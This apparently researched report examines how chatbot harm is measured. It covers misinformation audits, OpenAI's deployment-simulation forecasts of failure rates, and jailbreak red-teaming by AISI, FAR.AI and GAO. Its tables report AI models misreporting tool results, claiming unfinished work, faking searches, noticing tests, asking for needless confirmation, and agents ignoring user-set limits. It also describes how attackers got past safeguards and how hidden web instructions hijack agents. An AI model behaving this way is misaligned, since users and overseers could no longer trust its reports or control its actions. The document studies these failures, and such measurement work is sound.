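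There is some evidence of benefit, but it comes from AI tools made for mental health rather than general chatbots. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* cites a handful of studies suggesting that these tools can improve symptoms and well-being. However, a tool with clinical staff behind it may do much better than a general chatbot, and feeling better doesn't necessarily make someone less likely to attempt suicide.

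Total harm also depends on what kind of help, if any, a chatbot replaces. A mediocre reply that mentions a crisis line might still benefit someone who would otherwise have told no one, but even a reply that meets every written standard could leave a person worse off if they would otherwise have called a therapist. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* points to a shortage of mental health clinicians that is often worst where suicide is most common. In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety how likely they would be to turn to a chatbot, compared with friends, family, professionals or anonymous sources online. The stated intentions of 58 people can't establish what millions of users would do.

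## How is harm measured while models and users change?

If a company changes its chatbot and then counts fewer bad replies, the new version may be better, or people may have started asking it different things. Running the old and new models on the same real conversations can separate these explanations. OpenAI has begun doing this before releases, and its method predicts large changes well but small ones poorly. In the company's counts of real replies, six of the nine types of forbidden content it tracked across four releases became more common between August 2025 and March 2026.

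### Usage drift

Usage drift is change over time in who uses a product and what they use it for. ChatGPT gained roughly 400 million weekly users between April 2025 and February 2026, and the new users may well ask for different things than earlier users.

Some uses are also spreading. The growth of Character.AI suggests that more people are talking to chatbots for company. Another newer use is news, which about 10% of Americans now get from chatbots at least sometimes, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026).

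As the earlier example of students' homework showed, a product's overall harm rate can change even if the rate for each use stays the same. With two groups of users:

overall rate = (share of use by A × rate for A) + (share of use by B × rate for B)

In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on the same 10 pro-China false claims in English and Mandarin. The chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. The overall rate would be 24.9% if a tenth of the people asking about such claims wrote in Mandarin and 28.5% if half did, even if no chatbot changed.

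The move from chat to agents also changes what counts as one opportunity for harm. A chatbot gives one reply at a time, but an agent may edit files, run programs and visit websites before it reports back. If one step in 10,000 does some damage, a task of 200 steps has about a 2% chance of including at least one damaging step. A company could truthfully report a harm rate of 0.01% per step or 2% per task. If it used to count replies and now counts steps, its old and new rates can't be compared.

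### When chatbots stopped declining to answer

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and catalogues false claims, has tested leading chatbots repeatedly since July 2024. Its audits provide a clear example of a product change that may have increased harm.

Each round of NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* tests chatbots on 10 false claims. Testers give every chatbot three prompts about each claim: a neutral question, a prompt that assumes the claim is true, and one written as if by someone trying to produce misinformation. Analysts then sort the answers into those that debunk the claim, those that repeat it, and non-responses, such as "I cannot provide an answer to this question". An answer that repeats the claim and merely urges caution still counts as repeating it.

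NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same year, the share of questions they didn't answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes both changes to developers' decision to let chatbots search the web and answer questions they used to decline. The chatbots then treated unreliable pages as credible, including some that propaganda networks had planted.

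The chatbots also gave more correct answers, debunking 51% of the claims in August 2024 and 65% in August 2025. Non-responses fell by 31 percentage points, while false answers rose by 17 points and correct answers by 14. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) likewise reported that the changes had made the chatbots more useful and accurate for some prompts.

So whether the chatbots got worse depends on whether non-responses count as failures. NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025) also gives a broader "fail rate", which adds non-responses to false answers and fell from 49% to 35%. For measuring harm, counting only false answers seems better, because people may believe a false answer but can look elsewhere if they get none. And if someone asks for propaganda, it is reasonable for a chatbot to decline.

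The broader count can also mislead when users switch products. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones. Most of the gap came from the Chinese chatbots declining to answer. Such refusals are a form of censorship and may do harm of their own, but they are different from telling people something false.

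### Why NewsGuard's audits don't give a clear trend

NewsGuard's headline compared one August with the next, but comparing other months gives different results. The first audit, in July 2024, produced 90 false answers out of 300, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*. The table adds the results for December 2024, from NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), and July 2025, from its *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

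| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The share of false answers nearly doubled in the year to August 2025, but fell by a third in the year to July 2025. Between July and August 2025 it rose by 15 percentage points, while non-responses fell by only 5, so fewer refusals can explain at most a third of that rise.

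The false claims probably explain much of the rest, because NewsGuard chooses new ones for each round. Each claim accounts for a tenth of the prompts. If one round includes a claim that fools every chatbot and the previous round didn't, that alone adds 10 points. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says the audits test claims in the month they are spreading, before many reliable articles exist for a chatbot to cite. NewsGuard (2025) attributed a poor result in June 2025 partly to breaking news about which reliable information was scarce or late. A month of confusing news can therefore make every chatbot look worse.

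Results for single chatbots are even less reliable because each is based on 30 prompts. The Decoder reports error rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini in August 2025, a difference of two answers. The search chatbot Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later, a decline too large to dismiss as a difference of a few answers.

Reusing the old claims would make the rounds easier to compare, but claims get easier to debunk as fact-checkers publish articles about them, and companies can fix the specific answers that a tester complained about. For example, NewsGuard and the broadcaster NPR tested six chatbots and several search engines in July 2026. After NPR shared the questions that Microsoft's search summaries had got wrong, those questions stopped producing a summary, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign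 propaganda* (2026). Asking them again would show an improvement, but it wouldn't show how Microsoft's summaries handle other false claims.

More recent results are somewhat better than those of August 2025. The rate of false answers was just over 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). In the July test with NPR, the six chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false claims. That test should have been easier, because it left out prompts from people trying to produce misinformation and some of its claims were seven months old. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. NPR found that the chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries above those results failed more often. People who switch from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore see fewer unchallenged falsehoods, though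 the chatbot still repeats some.

Tests designed for older features can also miss failures in new ones, as an audit of written answers would miss false claims spoken aloud. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, asked voice products to read out false claims in the style of a radio broadcast. ChatGPT Voice did so 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ always declined.

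NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It offers custom testing to AI companies and licenses its database of false claims to them (*Monthly AI False Claims Monitor*). It also promotes its own chatbot by saying that leading models spread false claims "on average 35% of the time" (NewsGuard). That was the average across chatbots in one month, up from 20% the month before.

### How deployment simulation works

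A developer can do something that NewsGuard can't, which is to test a new model on a random sample of what people actually asked the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. The method has five steps:

1. **Sample.** Take random user messages from recent production traffic, the real conversations that people have had with the current model. Keep everything in the conversation up to that message, and delete the reply and whatever came after it.
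2. **Regenerate.** Have the new model write the missing reply.
3. **Search.** Use an automated audit to look for kinds of bad behaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. **Count.** Have another AI model grade every new reply, using fixed instructions for each type of failure. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. **Check.** After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real replies and compare the result with the forecast.

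The first two steps deal with usage drift by keeping the conversations the same while the model changes. If the old and new models fail at different rates on the same messages, changes in usage can't be the cause.

Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT‑5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly all traditional tests as tests.

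The study used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT‑5, GPT‑5.1, GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4, which reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 types of failure, of which eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and nine were mostly forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They made the forecasts for GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2 in hindsight. For GPT‑5.4, they registered forecasts before its release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the real results.

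### Which failures became more common

Developers rarely publish failure rates in real use for several successive models, but the check in the fifth step produced them. Williams and colleagues give rates for nine types of disallowed content across all four releases.

| Bad replies per 100,000 | GPT‑5 | GPT‑5.1 | GPT‑5.2 | GPT‑5.4 | GPT‑5.4 compared with GPT‑5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 | ×1.6 |
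| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 | ×2.0 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 | ×3.4 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 | ×1.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 | ×5.1 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 | Up from almost none |
| Help with violent crime | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 | ×0.45 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 | ×0.37 |
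| Help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 | ×0.66 |

Rates fell in the three categories where a model helps somebody do something dangerous or illegal, and rose in the other six, which mostly cover offensive or sexual material. A fall in help with violent crime may matter more than a rise in harassment, so adding up the rates would not show whether ChatGPT became more harmful. The rates also don't measure severity.

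The rate of replies that helped with self-harm fell by about a third, but the total number of such replies would fall only if use grew by less than half. The lower rate may also be partly due to chance, because 3.7 per 100,000 is about 26 replies in the sample of about 700,000 from GPT‑5.4. The samples for the older models seem to have been smaller, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. It lists about 200,000 conversations for GPT‑5, where a single extremist reply would give a rate of 0.5 per 100,000, but it reports a rate of 0.1.

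For the other 11 types of failure, the paper's tables compare only GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4. They also show what the simulation had forecast.

| Bad replies per 100,000 | GPT‑5.2, actual | GPT‑5.4, forecast | GPT‑5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Stating facts its reasoning indicates are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
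| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have done work it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Using web search as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming experiences in the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
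| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Mentioning in its reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The researchers write that GPT‑5.4 failed about as often as GPT‑5.2 in many categories. By their own measure, nine of the 20 failure rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5. The rates for claims of unfinished work and overconfident answers hardly changed. Of the other 11 rates, seven rose and four fell. The rate of misreported tool results more than tripled, to about one reply in 480.

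Encouragement of emotional reliance rose two and a half times, although the simulation had forecast a slight fall. OpenAI reported an 80% improvement on this problem in October 2025, but for a different model, ChatGPT's default. The two results therefore don't form a single series, but they show that progress on one model may not carry over to the next.

The simulation can suggest whether a rise came from the model or from its users. On conversations from GPT‑5.2's time, the simulated rate of hateful replies rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000 when GPT‑5.4 replaced GPT‑5.2. The real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0, so the new model probably accounts for most of the increase. For sexual content, the simulated rate fell slightly, from 100.3 to 92.1, while the real rate rose from 88.7 to 110.2. GPT‑5.4 may have been a little stricter with the same requests while users made more of them. But both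 changes are small enough to be errors in the simulation.

### How good the forecasts were

To decide whether to release a model, a developer first needs to know which failures will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts.

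Three of the hard-prompt tests' six mistakes were about extremism. No model had ever failed the extremism test, so it could not show a rise or a fall. Without extremism, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and the hard prompts 7 out of 10, a much smaller lead. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times. Random guessing would be right about 7 times.

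The simulation also predicted the rates themselves reasonably well. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7.

However, one can also forecast without any simulation, by assuming that the new model will fail exactly as often as the last one. The researchers scored both methods on how improbable each forecast made the real result. If *p* is the forecast rate and *K* of *N* replies turn out to be bad, then:

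score = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

Lower scores are better. The simulation beat the simple method of using the last model's rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so there is no evidence that the simulation was better overall. The p-value had been 0.20 before the researchers corrected some errors in their data. One error was a mistyped rate for GPT‑5.2 (74 instead of 267.7), which had made the simple method look worse than it was.

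The overall result depends heavily on a few categories. For misreported tool results, the simulation forecast 198.2 per 100,000 and the real rate was 206.8, while using the previous model's rate of 65 as the forecast would have been far too low. That gain was roughly offset by made-up facts, where the simulation forecast less than half the real rate. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", the researchers' name for using web search as a calculator while pretending to have searched. The real rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been too low by a factor of about three.

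The simulation was more useful when rates changed substantially. In eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the last model's rate was. But nobody knows before release which categories will change that much. A forecast of a large rise may be a real warning or the result of a fault in the simulation, and OpenAI acknowledges that occasional large errors make such forecasts harder to trust.

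### How much of the error came from changed conversations

Williams and colleagues also ran GPT‑5.4 on conversations from its own period. This run used the same model and test setup as the run on GPT‑5.2's conversations, so the difference between their results comes from the conversations. The difference between this run and GPT‑5.4's real replies comes from the test setup. For example, simulated web searches didn't behave like real ones.

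The setup caused the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. Changes in the conversations alone caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. OpenAI considers this good news, since engineers can improve a setup more easily than they can predict what people will ask.

But a factor of 2.5 is large enough that it can hide the effect of a fix, and the two sets of conversations were only a few months apart. If a fix halves a failure rate while changes in the conversations multiply it by 2.5, the measured rate rises by 25% (0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25), and the fix seems to have increased failures.

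Rates also changed while the same model was in use, and for a typical category they varied more within one release than between consecutive releases. OpenAI was adjusting system prompts and other settings during those weeks, so usage drift was not the only cause. Someone who compared one week before an update with one week after it could easily mistake ordinary variation for the update's effect. Williams and colleagues suggest basing future forecasts on only the most recent conversations, which should reduce the error from drift.

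### What the simulation misses

Rare failures are the most serious gap. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would still occur 500 times in every 100 million messages. One that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. For failures like these, OpenAI still relies on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail.

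The sample also excludes business accounts, software that reaches the model through the API, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and "temporary chats", which ChatGPT doesn't keep in a user's history. Users who have told OpenAI not to use their conversations to improve its models are excluded too. People discussing something very private may be more likely to opt out in this way or use temporary chats, in which case the sample would contain too few of the conversations that matter most for some harms.

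The method regenerates only one reply, after a conversation that an older model helped to write. If a new model would gradually encourage a user's delusion over 50 messages, the simulation would not reproduce that conversation. OpenAI found in early experiments that simulating several replies did not meaningfully improve its forecasts. But those forecasts covered the average rate of each failure, and a slow build-up might affect too few conversations to change that average much.

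The AI graders also make mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a low score for hateful content on the company's hard prompts and traces it to requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow. If the graders of real conversations also count these translations as violations, some of the recorded rise in hate may come from an increase in translation requests.

Scores for older models can also change. Williams and colleagues cite figures from the GPT‑5.4 system card in which GPT‑5.2 failed 2.1% of the hard prompts about hate and GPT‑5.4 failed 5.7%. The GPT‑5.5 card, published the following month, gives failure rates of 7.3% for GPT‑5.2 and 5.7% for GPT‑5.4. GPT‑5.4 therefore did worse than GPT‑5.2 in the first card but better in the second. OpenAI explains that it takes the scores for older models from the latest versions of those models and that the tests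 vary somewhat.

OpenAI used the simulation before releasing GPT‑5.5 in April 2026, but in the system card it calls the method "experimental" and warns of "sometimes significant biases". The forecasts cover the model alone, without the filters around it, so OpenAI expects real rates to be lower. Some of the predicted rates of deception were higher than GPT‑5.4's, and others were lower.

### Simulating agents

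Researchers can't safely test an unreleased agent by having it repeat a real task, because it might delete files or leak information. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second AI model imitate the agent's tools. When the agent tried to run a command or open a web page, the second model wrote a plausible result. To make the results realistic, the researchers gave the second model the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to some online services.

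The researchers tested the imitation by showing another model a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asking which was real. The model mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

OpenAI then used about 120,000 of its employees' coding tasks to forecast how GPT‑5.5 would behave inside the company. GPT‑5.5 came out slightly worse than GPT‑5.4 in several categories, though nearly all the problems were minor. In some cases, the model ignored limits the user had set or changed code when the user had only asked a question. The rate of more serious problems was 0.01% for both models.

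GPT‑6 Astra, released in September 2026, triggered about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol, in simulations of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. But OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Graders that look for deception often rely on the model's written reasoning, so fewer warnings could mean less bad behaviour, less visible bad behaviour, or both.

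All of these tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, who probably use agents differently from the public. OpenAI says in the GPT‑5.5 card that such results do not directly measure safety for outside users. With Astra, OpenAI began monitoring all external use in which the model operates tools. If OpenAI publishes the results, they could eventually show how often agents fail when customers use them.

### Testing with public conversations

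Outside researchers can't normally run a deployment simulation, because they don't have the conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT‑3.5 and GPT‑4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote.

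Sheahan and Carroll, who both work on the simulation at OpenAI, took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each. They used the failure rates in the new replies to forecast those in real ChatGPT use, and the forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average. GPT‑5.1's rewritten replies included calculator hacking at roughly the rate that occurred in real use, although no earlier model had behaved that way.

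In the main paper's comparison, estimated failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat and 1.75 when based on recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly showed which of two models would fail less often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to follow most changes between releases.

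The forecasts were weakest for six types of failure connected with agents, such as misreporting tool results or claiming that unfinished work is complete. Sheahan and Carroll report that the errors there were about 37 times as large as for the other types. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all eight types of deception and similar misbehaviour, which include these six, so a few extreme misses may account for much of it. The forecasts were weak for these failures because few of the sampled conversations resemble the long tasks that people now give to agents. About two-thirds contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consist only of a greeting. The test also measured the forecasts against ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so it doesn't show how well WildChat would predict the behaviour of a coding agent.

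External researchers also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When the graders worked without it, the average forecast error for the deception categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although forecasts of concealed uncertainty got much worse.

Unlike private data, WildChat lets researchers compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT‑5.4 judge the replies. They acknowledge that an OpenAI model may favour other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out favouritism. More reassuringly, published results from Petri, a testing tool built by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, put the 11 models covered by both tests in almost the same order. Petri uses invented conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, and Sheahan and Carroll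 aren't sure why two such different tests produce such similar rankings. Both may measure how well a model behaves in general, in which case neither ranking would reveal much about rare and dangerous failures.

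## Do guardrails hold against people trying to break them?

Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, have got past the safeguards of every AI system they have tested by red-teaming, or playing the attacker. However, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also shows that this now takes them hours instead of minutes on the best-defended systems.

### What red-teaming measures

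A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its guardrails should block. Some testers report the share of attempts that succeed, while others report how many hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak. Others count universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work on a wide range of harmful requests.

The success rate per attempt can look reassuringly low. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI models, gives the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons. It is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT‑6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. But attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

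chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (made-up example) | 10% | 63% |
| 1.4% (GPT‑6.2 Astra) | 13% | 76% |
| 5.7% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 44% | Over 99% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a filter blocks a request once, it will probably block the hundredth copy too. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts, and one who loses their account after 10 attempts will do worse.

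These measures don't show how often people are harmed, because the testers choose the attempts and nobody gets hurt. The number of successful attacks in real use also depends on how often criminals try. A successful attack leads to harm only if the criminal gets accurate information, can use it and goes through with the plan. AISI warns that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, since it doesn't show whether the answer is correct or whether a novice could follow it.

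It is also hard to estimate harm from the hours an expert needs to break a guardrail. A novice might need far longer than an expert to invent a jailbreak, but only minutes to copy a published one. The number of universal jailbreaks is an imperfect measure too, because an attacker needs only one. Cutting the number from 100 to 10 makes them harder to find, but anyone who finds one gets as much help as before.

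### Where attacks have become harder

AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than seven hours in the later one. The first jailbreak used a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new technique. AISI attributes the increase to extra layers of protection, such as filters that monitor conversations in real time, and to companies' greater efforts to find and repair universal jailbreaks.

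Two systems aren't enough to establish a steady trend, and biology is one of the most heavily defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), AISI's head of red-teaming, described a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. A system card, the safety report a company publishes with a new model, can therefore make the model look robust, but Davies said people then quickly post examples of its toxic output.

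Biological weapons may be easier to guard against than hacking, because few people have an innocent reason to ask for help with them, while network defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. OpenAI released GPT‑5.5 in April 2026 with what it called its strongest safeguards to date. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. AISI later found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT‑5.6 launched, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security company Penligent.

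Breaking the guardrails on hacking took six hours in 2026, and breaking those on biology took seven hours a year earlier. Because the subjects are different, guardrails may still have improved over that year. If hacking was among the subjects that took 10 minutes in 2025, six hours would be a large improvement.

Guardrails on open-weight models have improved much less, because people who download a model can easily remove its refusals and turn off its filters. Davies estimated that such models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI sees early evidence that developers can keep a model from learning some dangerous skills by leaving harmful material out of its training data, but it is still unclear how well this would work in practice.

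Agents that browse the web can also fail when the user means no harm. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that follows them as if they came from its user may leak data or spend money. A low success rate is less reassuring here because many agents can read the same page. If 50,000 agents read it and the attack works on 1% of them, 500 agents are hijacked.

More capable models don't seem to be much better at resisting attacks. AISI and Gray Swan measured how well models resisted attacks from a public contest on agent security, and compared the results with the models' scores on a standard capability test. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into them.

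### Attacks that some models withstood

A few models have undergone a large set of attacks without a universal jailbreak. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models for *AI Security Leaderboard*, part of a project by the nonprofit research group FAR.AI. They built 1,000 of the attacks by combining techniques at random and 500 with guidance from an experienced red-teamer. Most of the techniques were already public. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

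| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices. They are also based on random search. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones, so an expert with the same tools would probably spend much less than $58.

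FAR.AI's own summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that withstanding these attacks is "not a certificate of safety". The statistics support this caution, because even if 0.3% of all possible attacks worked, 1,000 random tries would have about a 5% chance of finding none. The researchers' techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so about 300,000 working combinations could exist without the test having found one.

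The same 1,500 attacks also produced no universal jailbreak for GPT‑5.5, which AISI had jailbroken in six hours. OpenAI's updates may have helped, but the tests also differed. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which they consider powerful but often more complex and expensive. A model can withstand many fixed attacks and still fail against someone who adapts to its replies.

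Amazon researchers also found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, according to CybersecAsia, and US export controls then led to a temporary worldwide shutdown of the model. Anthropic brought the model back with an updated filter that it says blocks that jailbreak more than 99% of the time. This suggests the company fixed a known weakness, but the figure doesn't cover attacks that nobody has reported yet.

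Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to report one. Some fixable weaknesses may therefore remain because the people who found them feared the consequences of reporting them.

FAR.AI's counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The researchers checked 600 replies by hand and found that their automated graders had missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other replies. At those error rates, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. Correcting the counts wouldn't change the ranking, because the gap between the two pairs of models is so wide.

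A newer version of a product isn't necessarily better defended. The expert found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the expert found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. A company could truthfully advertise the improvement in biology even if its product had become easier to misuse in another field.

Rohin Shah, who directs work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security. FAR.AI's test did leave out many subjects. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes that it doesn't cover non-violent crime, hate or self-harm, which also come up in general-purpose chatbots. If companies have weaker guardrails on those subjects, as Davies's example suggests, even the two strongest models may be much easier to break there.

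Still, the test is good evidence that work on safeguards makes them harder to break. The two models that withstood it come from companies that have spent more than a year improving several layers of defence, and Timm and colleagues say the methods are public and already in use. Other developers could adopt them without a scientific breakthrough.

### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO reported in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) that all four gave its investigators information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. Two chatbots gave information about an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties, and two about attacking the electrical grid to cause economic harm. Each took less than 12 hours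 to turn existing information into a workable plan, which GAO would otherwise expect to take weeks or months.

In every test, the guardrails responded in some way, such as by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), an article by a businessman who writes about chatbot failures, reports that GAO's investigators posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. Their prepared prompts failed on all four chatbots, and they got past the guardrails only after improvising. GAO had planned to give up on a chatbot after 24 working hours, but the investigators succeeded with each one in less than 12.

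Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies and told GAO that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policies. That rate is close to the 1% in the worked example, and GAO still obtained a viable plan. The plan may have depended on those three replies, or it may have come from many replies that each looked acceptable. In the second case, eliminating every reply that breaks OpenAI's policies would not solve the problem.

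The tests show that somebody without special access could get past the guardrails of four popular products, but they don't show how often people do. GAO tested each chatbot in only one of the two scenarios and didn't reveal which result came from which company, so nobody can use the results to rank the chatbots. The companies have since changed their products, and GAO would need to repeat the tests to find out whether the changes helped.

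GAO couldn't verify every step of the plans, and it didn't build a device or attack anything. It counted a plan as viable if a person could probably carry it out, whether or not the attack then succeeded. The tests therefore come closer to measuring real harm than a count of forbidden replies does, but they are still far from measuring injuries.

### Why tests need results with and without safeguards

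A low failure rate can mean that a model has strong guardrails or that it is too weak to be dangerous. If a model completes 80% of a set of dangerous tasks without its guardrails and 8% with them, the guardrails prevent 90% of the successes. A weaker model might complete 8% with or without guardrails. Its guardrails would prevent nothing, but both models would get the same score in a test of the finished product.

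In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tried to separate knowledge from willingness to help in four now-old models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they tested knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone making a weapon might send.

| Model | Correct answers to harmless questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
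|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

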